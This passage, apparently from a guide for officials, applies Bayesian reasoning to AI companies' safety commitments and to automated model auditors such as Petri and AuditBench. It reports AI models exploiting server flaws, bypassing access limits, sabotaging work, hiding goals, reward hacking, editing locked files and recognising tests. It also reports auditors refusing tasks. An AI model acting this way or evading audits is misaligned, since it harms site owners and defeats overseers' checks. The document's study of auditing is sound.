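The clearest case concerns xAI, whose framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher objects that a model acting as an agent may be more dangerous. Because the promise specified a test and a limit, outsiders can check whether xAI kept it, unless the framework made an exception for coding models. If 2 per cent of careful companies and 20 per cent of careless ones would break such a clear rule within a week, the failure multiplies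 the odds that xAI is careless by 10.

Google's case is harder to judge. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". The company first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had carried out further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If the further evaluations took place before launch, Google kept its promise to evaluate, and its main failure was not publishing evidence that it had done so.

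The Midas Project doesn't count the promises that companies keep, so an official can't calculate a failure rate from its list. Gallagher also has a position to defend, which is that companies shouldn't write the rules used to judge them. The list is most useful as a set of leads, and the official should check each one against the text of the promise.

### Failures that companies don't report

Suppose one company reports 80 per cent of its failures and lists five, while another reports 10 per cent and lists one. To estimate how many failures each has had, the official divides by the share reported:

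actual failures ≈ reported failures ÷ share reported

The first company has had about six failures and the second about ten, even though the first has the longer list. The second estimate is very rough because it depends on a single report. If every total was equally likely beforehand, the 95 per cent range is 5 to 10 for the first company and 3 to 53 for the second.

A long list of reported failures can be evidence of care. Suppose a careful company averages five failures a year and reports 80 per cent of them, while a careless one averages ten and reports 10 per cent. The careful company will then report about four failures a year on average, and the careless one about one. If failures occur independently, a list of five is about 50 times as probable from the careful company, while a list of one is about five times as probable from the careless company. This reasoning works only if the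 list contains failures that a careless company would rather hide. Once officials reward long lists, any company can fill one with trivial faults.

The share of its failures that a company reports is hard to estimate because it depends on both the share the company notices and the share of those it discloses. A company that notices half its failures and discloses a fifth of those reports 10 per cent of them.

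How many failures a company notices depends heavily on whether it looks for them. Fortune reports that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found some that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed that incident in September, so its public record had looked cleaner than it was for more than seven months. A company that has never searched this way could have had just as many incidents without knowing it.

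After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive. A scan that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of detecting all four, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than unknown ones.

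Failures that outsiders discover on their own can help show what share of its failures a company reports. If outsiders find ten and the company had already reported eight of them, it probably reports about 80 per cent of failures of that kind. This estimate will be too high if outsiders mostly find obvious failures, which the company is also most likely to report.

Penalising a company for each failure it reports gives it a reason to stop reporting. Let R be the penalty for a failure that the company reports, whether in lost trust, lost sales or fines. If it hides the failure, outsiders expose it with probability d, and the company then pays R plus an extra penalty C for the concealment. Reporting is cheaper for the company only if

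R < d × (R + C)

If outsiders expose one hidden failure in ten, the extra penalty for concealment has to be more than nine times the ordinary penalty. If they expose half, it only has to be larger than the ordinary penalty. An official who wants honest reports can therefore soften the response to reported failures, punish concealment more heavily or pay for outside audits that make exposure more likely. The official shouldn't ignore reported failures altogether, because they still show how well the company's safeguards work.

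### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If only the most careful company stops, the others will lead the field, which may make everyone less safe.

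However, Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise that lapses once it becomes expensive was never a costly signal. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient. Gallagher adds that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with it, so its more detailed promises were never legally binding.

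Whether Anthropic would have paused is untested, because it withdrew the promise without announcing that a model had triggered it. But Gallagher notes that the major American developers had also promised in Seoul to maintain and follow their frameworks. Read strictly, Anthropic broke that promise when it removed its framework's central commitment, though a looser reading lets companies revise their frameworks as they learn. In either case, the failure concerns the company's willingness to keep its word when doing so is against its interests. It has little to do with technical skill, or with lying, since Anthropic published the change.

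The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. If 70 per cent of careful companies and 90 per cent of careless ones would do so under the same pressure, Anthropic's change divides the odds that it is careful by only about 1.3. The change should do more to reduce the official's trust in pause promises in general, including those of companies that haven't yet had to choose whether to keep them.

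Anthropic later paused some training, although no commitment required it to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the pause and similar steps at OpenAI, but reports that neither company is stopping. A careless company might also pause briefly after a public embarrassment.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*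 (2026) reports that the form was a message to a local police department, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 said it might have information about a homicide.

The models' actions are failures of competence, because neither their training nor the company's controls prevented them. The report is a success for openness, because Anthropic published cases that the public hadn't known about, notified each agency and briefed the White House. A careless company would have been tempted to keep quiet about cases that had done little harm. Anthropic also restricted some internet access during training.

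The report deserves less than full credit for two reasons. First, even a careless company had some reason to disclose the cases, because the website owners might have traced the actions anyway and a cover-up would have been especially damaging after the summer's incidents. Second, Anthropic itself judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and outsiders can't easily check this because it didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

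Anthropic's first judgement of its own incidents has been too mild before. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently taken its targets for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation because it now thought that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

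The correction shows that Anthropic lacked skill in July but was honest in September. An official should therefore trust Anthropic's account of which incidents it has found more than its early explanations of them. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate and see confidential information from its staff. The company is taking a risk by doing this, since METR may contradict it.

### The November statement

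On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signatures. The official should record the statement as a safety claim about Anthropic, not as another failure by the company. The statement doesn't define "safe", so nobody can score the claim as a whole.

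Everyone signed the same text and mostly knew the same facts, so the signatures don't amount to 1,000 separate findings. Their judgements are probably somewhat more independent because the signatories range from people who want AI development to go as fast as possible to people who want it to stop. Some work for possible competitors, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Others had already judged Anthropic elsewhere, so their signatures add little to the scorecards. They include Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, one of the institute's seven graders; and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project. But the institute's index had ranked Anthropic first in July, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain the views of the institute's signatories.

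The official can check the particular charges. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three from the Center for AI Safety:

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping the commitment to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the policy is true, although the statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's interview in TIME. The failure it describes should already be in the record, so the official shouldn't count it again.

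The charge about self-improving AI is harder to weigh. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year while Amodei calls for a slowdown. A careful company might do this if it believed less careful ones would otherwise win, but a careless one might do the same and use the warnings as advertising. The call for a slowdown doesn't show which kind of company Anthropic is, because making it commits the company to little. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals from Anthropic and other leading companies would take effect only if developers in several countries agreed to stop together, and no company has committed to moving first.

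In October, before the statement appeared, Amodei defended the company by citing the Mythos delay and its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. Both decisions lost the company sales, but refusing those firms is better evidence of its views on national security than of how carefully it builds models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. The index's grades fit that view, since Anthropic came first with a C+ and got a D+ for its handling of existential risks. Officials need the ranking to choose between suppliers, but to decide whether to allow a release, they need to know whether the best company is safe enough.

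### OpenAI's withheld model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

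This looks like a success. The tests found a problem before release, which is evidence of competence, and the company accepted a delay because of it, which is evidence of care. Critics accused OpenAI of doing the opposite in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and interpreted its own framework in the way that allowed the release.

One argument against giving OpenAI much credit for withholding the model is that customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a careless company might also have withheld it as a poor product. If 80 per cent of careful companies and 20 per cent of careless ones would have withheld it, the decision counts 4 to 1 in OpenAI's favour. If half the careless ones would have done so for commercial reasons, it counts only 1.6 to 1. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI had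 been less cautious earlier that September, when it released GPT-6 Astra despite concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

OpenAI acted on its own warning, so its forecast of harm remains untested. Outsiders could still check the test results if OpenAI released them. The official should ask in particular whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, with the same thresholds. If OpenAI relaxed the tests, the delay is much weaker evidence of care.

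## Judging automated auditors by tests with known answers

Evaluators can measure how often an automated auditor is right by building faulty models and checking whether it finds the faults. They can't test a researcher's forecast of catastrophe or a company's promise to pause this way, because they have to wait to see whether the forecast comes true or the company keeps its promise. Tests can measure an auditor's detection rate, which is the share of unsafe models it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe models it flags.

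### How Petri works

Petri is an auditing tool that Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to test, called a seed instruction. An AI model, the auditor, turns this into a scenario for the model under test, the target. The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the users, and invents the target's tools and the results they return. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers read the transcripts with the worst scores.

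In Petri's first public trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies heavily on Petri when testing whether models would sabotage AI research.

Petri produces scores, so someone has to choose the score at which a model is flagged. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios.

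### Building a record with planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a flaw and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. People are hard to study with these games because they can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts for a large sample. Researchers can, however, restart an AI agent from the same point as many times as they like.

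In 2025 Anthropic tested three auditing agents in this way. The first investigated a model with a hidden goal and found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when a separate agent pooled the findings of many such investigations. The second of the three was given a behaviour to look for and had to build a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

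VentureBeat adds that the second agent's test consisted of five runs on each of ten models, and that the agent had trouble with subtle behaviours such as self-promotion and deliberately poor work on research. An official shouldn't use the 88 per cent as a detection rate for an ordinary audit, since nobody tells an ordinary auditor what to look for. The 42 per cent is limited because it comes from a single flaw in a single model, and Anthropic had also used that game to develop the agent.

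In a larger test that followed, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

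| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a method of steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |

Two of the additions made the agent worse. Some tools gave it false leads, and it often underused good tools or misread their results. An official therefore needs results for the whole system to judge an auditor, not just evidence that its tools are good. The second row isn't Petri's own detection rate, because most of the Petri scenarios in this test concerned sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved.

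Each success rate comes from 896 runs on only 56 models, four versions of each of 14 behaviours. If results for versions of the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. The averages also cover large differences. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour labelled Animal Welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, it never succeeded without extra tools, but it succeeded 88 per cent of the time with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

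### Tests that include safe models

AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a flaw. An agent that named ten plausible flaws in every model it saw might do well on AuditBench, but it would not help anyone decide which models to release.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included safe models in a blind test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three of the five models would sabotage the company's work and made no special effort to avoid detection, while the other two were harmless. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

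Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but these were hard to find among thousands of transcripts showing milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri would have succeeded without the researcher if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Claude model available at the time.

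Five models are too few to establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. At 95 per cent confidence, a researcher who finds all three saboteurs could have a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, and one who raises no false alarms on the two harmless models could have a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent.

The best figures for false alarms come from a narrower task. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and a customer could use this to remove the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an agent that looks for such misuse. It audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 60.1 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent.

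A 1 per cent rate here means one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid that one, detection fell to 6.2 per cent, so a single odd audit can change the result a lot. The agent could also read the customer's training data and question the original model, which most outside auditors of a new model can't do. Some of its false alarms may have been partly right, because harmless training can accidentally weaken safeguards.

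### Gram and the lack of an answer key

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that audits the company's Gemini models for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of complete runs through 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage. Many cases came from "overeagerness", in which a model played its role too enthusiastically or pursued its task too hard. When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave, the rate tended to fall close to zero.

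The 2 to 3 per cent is neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows in advance how often Gemini would sabotage real work. The rate could have fallen towards zero for at least two reasons. The artificial scenarios may have provoked behaviour that would never occur in practice, which would make many of the flags false alarms. Or the gentler scenarios may have given a real tendency less chance to appear. An official could help decide between these explanations by running the gentler version on a model with a planted tendency to sabotage. If Gram still detected it, the low rate for Gemini would be much more reassuring.

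### What a flag and a clean report are worth

Suppose that 2 per cent of models are unsafe, and that an auditor detects 40 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 are unsafe, and the auditor flags 8 and misses 12. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models and clears 931.

probability of being unsafe after a flag = 8 ÷ (8 + 49) = 14 per cent

probability of being unsafe after a clean report = 12 ÷ (12 + 931) = 1.27 per cent

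A flag multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 8 (0.40/0.05), while a clean report divides them by about 1.6 (0.95/0.60). The p + q rule applies here too, with the detection rate as p and the false-alarm rate as q. Their sum is 0.45, which is below 1, so a flag shifts the odds more than a clean report does. Even so, six in seven flags are false alarms, because safe models outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1.

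The same auditor gives very different answers when unsafe models are rarer or more common.

| Share of models that are unsafe | Chance of being unsafe after a flag | Chance of being unsafe after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 14% | 1.27% |
| 10% | 47% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 77% | 21% |
| 60% | 92% | 49% |

The last row has the same share of unsafe models as Treutlein and colleagues' test, in which three of the five models were saboteurs. If 92 per cent of an auditor's flags are correct in such a test, only 14 per cent would be correct where 2 per cent of models are unsafe. Auditing games deliberately include many faulty models, so an official should take the detection and false-alarm rates from them and ignore the share of flags that were correct. Nobody knows the share of unsafe models among new releases, and it depends on how bad a fault has to be to count. The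 official should therefore try several values, as with the choice of a comparison group.

Flags and clean reports also improve for different reasons. The next table keeps the share of unsafe models at 2 per cent. Its last two rows use Egler and colleagues' rates as if they held for new models.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of being unsafe after a flag | Chance of being unsafe after a clean report |
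|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 14% | 1.27% |
| 40% | 1% | 45% | 1.22% |
| 90% | 5% | 27% | 0.21% |
| 56.2% | 1% | 53% | 0.89% |
| 60.1% | 5% | 20% | 0.85% |

Cutting false alarms makes an auditor's flags far more informative but does almost nothing for its clean reports. Those improve substantially only when the auditor misses fewer unsafe models. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an auditor would have to detect 88 per cent of unsafe models for its clean reports to be as informative as the flags in the first row. None of the AuditBench agents came near that detection rate on average, even with ten guesses.

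### Checking a flag

A flagged model has a 14 per cent chance of being unsafe, but an official can improve on that estimate because each flag comes with a transcript. A person can read what the target did, run the scenario again, and change details to see what caused the behaviour. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false alarms. Of the 57 flagged models, they would confirm about 7 unsafe ones and 2 or 3 safe ones, so a model with a confirmed flag would have about a 75 per cent chance of being unsafe. Anthropic similarly says of Petri that individual cases of bad behaviour are informative whatever the average scores are.

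Checking a flagged behaviour can also change how we interpret it. Petri found models trying to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. When Anthropic changed the scenarios so that the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets, models sometimes still tried to report it. The behaviour was real, but the models seemed to be following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

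In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) asked three coding models to edit a locked file. The models bypassed the lock, or tried to, in 87% to 94% of audits. A model could reasonably have taken the lock for a fault that needed fixing, so the researchers reran the audits with a written rule against editing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13% of audits. The flags against Kimi K3 therefore deserve much more weight than those against the other two.

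When an auditor reports no bad behaviour, reviewers have no finding to reproduce. They can reread the transcripts and may find bad behaviour that the judge missed, but they can't read conversations the auditor never had. Beyond that, as with software tests that all pass, they can only check the method, in this case by planting a flaw in a copy of the same model and repeating the audit.

Repeating an audit helps less than it seems to, because the auditor may miss the same flaws each time. AuditBench shows that an agent can find some flaws nearly every time and others almost never. Suppose an auditor flags half of the unsafe models 75 per cent of the time, and the other half only 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it flags safe ones. Ten clean reports in a row would lower the probability that a model is unsafe from 2 per cent to only 1 per cent, and more clean reports couldn't lower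 it further, because the auditor can't detect the remaining flaws. If each audit instead had an independent 40 per cent chance of detecting any unsafe model, the average detection rate would be the same, but ten clean reports would lower the probability to 0.02 per cent.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An auditor's detection rate on planted flaws applies to a new model only if that model's natural flaws are about as easy to find. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters, since the way they planted a behaviour strongly affected how easily the agent found it. With the best set of tools, the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models made in one way, but the same tools brought only modest gains on models made in another. If flaws planted in two ways differ this much in how hard they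 are to find, natural flaws could easily differ from both.

The models in AuditBench are also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than today's leading models, and the investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger agent would probably find more, but a stronger target might hide its flaws better. We can't tell from AuditBench which effect is larger.

Anthropic's third agent found behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations could drift into. But a list of discoveries leaves out what the auditor missed, and there has been at least one known miss. Petri was part of the testing that gave Anthropic no warning of the severe misalignment behind Claude's 2026 break-ins. This single case can't supply a detection rate, especially since the testing included much besides Petri, but it is a good reason to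 treat rates from planted flaws as optimistic until someone has compared them with more faults discovered after release.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which would make clean reports too common. To make tests harder to detect, Petri 2.0 uses a separate model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for revision. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3 per cent. The checker alone cut it by 37.2 per cent and the new instructions alone by 21.7 per cent.

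These figures cover only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much. A 47 per cent relative cut also leaves more than half of the problem.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure that doesn't depend on the target's own statements. They showed a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. The judge chose ordinary Petri audits 4.6 per cent of the time. When they gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tools and code to work from, the figure rose to 32.8 per cent.

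The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its coding tasks about as often in the more realistic audits as in the others. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests the less realistic audits hadn't missed much cheating. But Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. Audits about a model resisting shutdown remained easy to spot, reaching only 19.3 per cent even after the researchers improved the instructions and materials. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. An auditor may therefore never be able to produce a dangerous scenario that a model takes for real.

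Lim and Neo avoid inventing most of the scenario by having their auditor continue a recorded session between a programmer and a coding model from partway through. In comparisons with other real sessions, a judge chose the continued sessions as real 42 per cent of the time and the original sessions 43 per cent. It chose Petri audits written from scratch 29 per cent of the time. Models voiced a suspicion, even an uncertain one, in only five of the 900 continued audits. The realism comparison used only ten original sessions, all about coding, so it can't show that the method would work for other kinds of audit.

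Petri's third version, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish that can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the real software around it.

### Clean reports from audits that tested nothing

Realism can make an audit weaker in another way. After the changes in Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and stood out less, so some models never noticed them. Lim and Neo had the same problem with a scenario in which a model could use a colleague's login details without permission. Models did so in only 1 to 6 of every 100 audits, depending on the model, but in some of the other audits the model never ran a command that would have revealed the details. If a model misused the details in 6 of 100 audits but had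 the opportunity in only 30, it misused them in 20 per cent of the audits where it could have.

Some audits never test the target. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so nothing happened and the transcript got the lowest possible score for bad behaviour. The paper also leaves out a set of audits because GPT-5.6, as the auditor, refused to carry out many of them. *ANCHOR* (2026) argues that existing auditors often refuse to play malicious users, or fail to get harmful results when they do, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic. An official should ask how many audits gave the target a real opportunity to misbehave, and count the rest as untested cases.

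Even a properly run audit can depend on small choices about what the auditor reads. Slater and colleagues studied reward hacking, meaning the use of an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Giving the auditor an unrelated codebase lowered one average score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related test, along with a summary of that test, raised another from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary alone produced most of that increase, perhaps because it gave the auditor ideas for setting up a tempting task. An official who flagged every model scoring above 4 would have flagged or cleared the same target depending on what the auditor had read. A detection rate therefore applies only to the exact setup in which it was measured, and a developer who changes the setup needs to measure it again.

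### Errors by the judge

The judge can miss bad behaviour or report it where there is none. Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three judge models. Agreement between the judges was only moderate, ranging from 0.63 to 0.75 across three kinds of behaviour, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Petri 2.0's published comparisons also use three judges (from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and two auditors. Using several models makes the results depend less on one model's quirks, though all of them may overlook the same thing.

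Lim and Neo compared their judges with a human reader on 30 audits. The reader could decide 18 of the 20 cases about locked files and login details, and agreed with the judge on all 18. With so few cases, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. In the third scenario, users only asked questions, and the judge had to decide whether the model had changed files anyway. The reader agreed with the judge in 7 of 10 cases. By the reader's standard, only about 55 per cent of this judge's flags across the full set of audits would be correct.

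Lim and Neo think the reader was wrong. In the disputed cases, the model had changed only comments or documents. The reader treated these changes as unimportant, but the written rule counted any edit, so Lim and Neo are right about the rule. An official who cares only about changes to how a program works should still use the reader's standard, under which nearly half of these flags are false alarms.

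The choice of judge matters more when a company audits its own models. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had built both Petri and Sonnet 4.5, and it acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral. This makes it harder for a company to bias the tool in its own favour, but a company that runs Petri on its own model still chooses the scenarios, the judges and the threshold for a flag.

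## Deciding how far to rely on a source

The auditor in the earlier example misses 60 per cent of unsafe models, so a model that gets a clean report still has a 1.27 per cent chance of being unsafe. An official has to decide whether that chance is low enough to allow the model's release. More evidence can change the figure, but the decision also depends on how much good a safe model would do and how much harm an unsafe one would cause.

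### The decision threshold

Let x be the probability that a safety claim is false. Relying on the claim brings a benefit B if it is true and a loss L if it is false, both compared with not relying on it. The average result of relying on it is therefore (1 − x) × B − x × L. This is positive when

x < B/(B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the official should not allow the release based only on one clean report.

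Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a version that Pauker and Kassirer introduced, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient, and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. Blocking a model resembles treatment, since it prevents the loss L if the model is unsafe and forgoes the benefit B if it is safe. Using L as the benefit of treatment and B as the harm, the doctors' formula gives B/(B + L) again.

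| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable chance that the claim is false | After a clean report (1.27%) | After a flag (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | Rely | Rely |
| 9 times | 10% | Rely | Don't rely |
| 99 times | 1% | Don't rely | Don't rely |
| 999 times | 0.1% | Don't rely | Don't rely |

Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still make different decisions. A firm might reasonably draft advertisements with a model that the auditor has flagged, since its staff will check the drafts anyway. A power grid operator might reasonably refuse to use even a model that the auditor has cleared.

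### Counting the damage twice

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, that changes how much evidence the official needs, but not what the evidence shows. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) gives the example of a man in a bar who thinks a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman with at least a 1 per cent chance of being interested. If he knows that the true figure is 2 per cent, he will approach everyone and fail 98 per cent of the time without having overestimated his chances. Likewise, an official who blocks every model with a 1.27 per cent chance of being unsafe will block about 78 safe models for each unsafe one. With L at 99 times B, this is the right policy, though critics may call it paranoid.

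The consequences of a wrong decision should affect the threshold for relying on a claim, but not the estimated probability that the claim is false. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of a reliable developer's safety claims prove false, and 2 per cent of an unreliable one's, so that any given claim is four times as likely to prove false if the developer is unreliable. An official who was 90 per cent sure that a developer was reliable should be 69 per cent sure after one false claim. The chance that the developer's next claim is false is then 0.96 per cent, just under the threshold.

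Suppose the official counts the failure 40 to 1 because it did enormous damage. The estimated chance that the developer is reliable falls to 18 per cent, the chance that its next claim is false rises to 1.7 per cent, and the official stops relying on the developer. But the threshold is as low as 1 per cent only because a false claim could do so much damage, so the official has counted the damage twice.

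Multiplying the odds that a claim is false by some number, because a mistake would be harmful, has the same effect as multiplying L by that number. An official who multiplies the odds by ten in effect lowers the threshold from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and will block many models whose release would do more good than harm on average.

A severe failure can still be better evidence than a mild one. If reliable developers check their most dangerous models more thoroughly, they will rarely miss serious problems, so a serious miss might count 10 to 1 against a developer instead of 4 to 1. That extra weight reflects how the developer checks its models, so it should be the same when luck prevents any damage. The official may also learn from a disaster that L is larger than anyone thought, which is a good reason to lower the threshold.

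Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a different kind of double counting. When doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, they can count the chance of that event twice, once as the probability of disease and again as part of the harm. An official can make the same mistake with the word "unsafe". Suppose that one flawed model in ten causes a disaster with a harm of 990 times B, and the other nine do neither good nor harm. The average harm from a flawed model is then 99 times B. The official can compare the 1.27 per cent chance of a flaw with a threshold of 1 per cent, or the 0.127 per cent chance of a disaster with a threshold of about 0.1 per cent. Either way, the official should block the model. An official who compares 0.127 per cent with 1 per cent counts the one-in-ten chance twice and wrongly allows the release.

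### Adding a second auditor

If a second auditor with the same error rates but independent errors also gives a clean report, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.81 per cent. That is below the threshold, so the official can allow the release. If one auditor clears the model and the other flags it, the chance is 9.3 per cent, because a flag is much stronger evidence than a clean report.

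Two auditors with the same blind spots are worth much less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two sources make the same mistake. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of unsafe models, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

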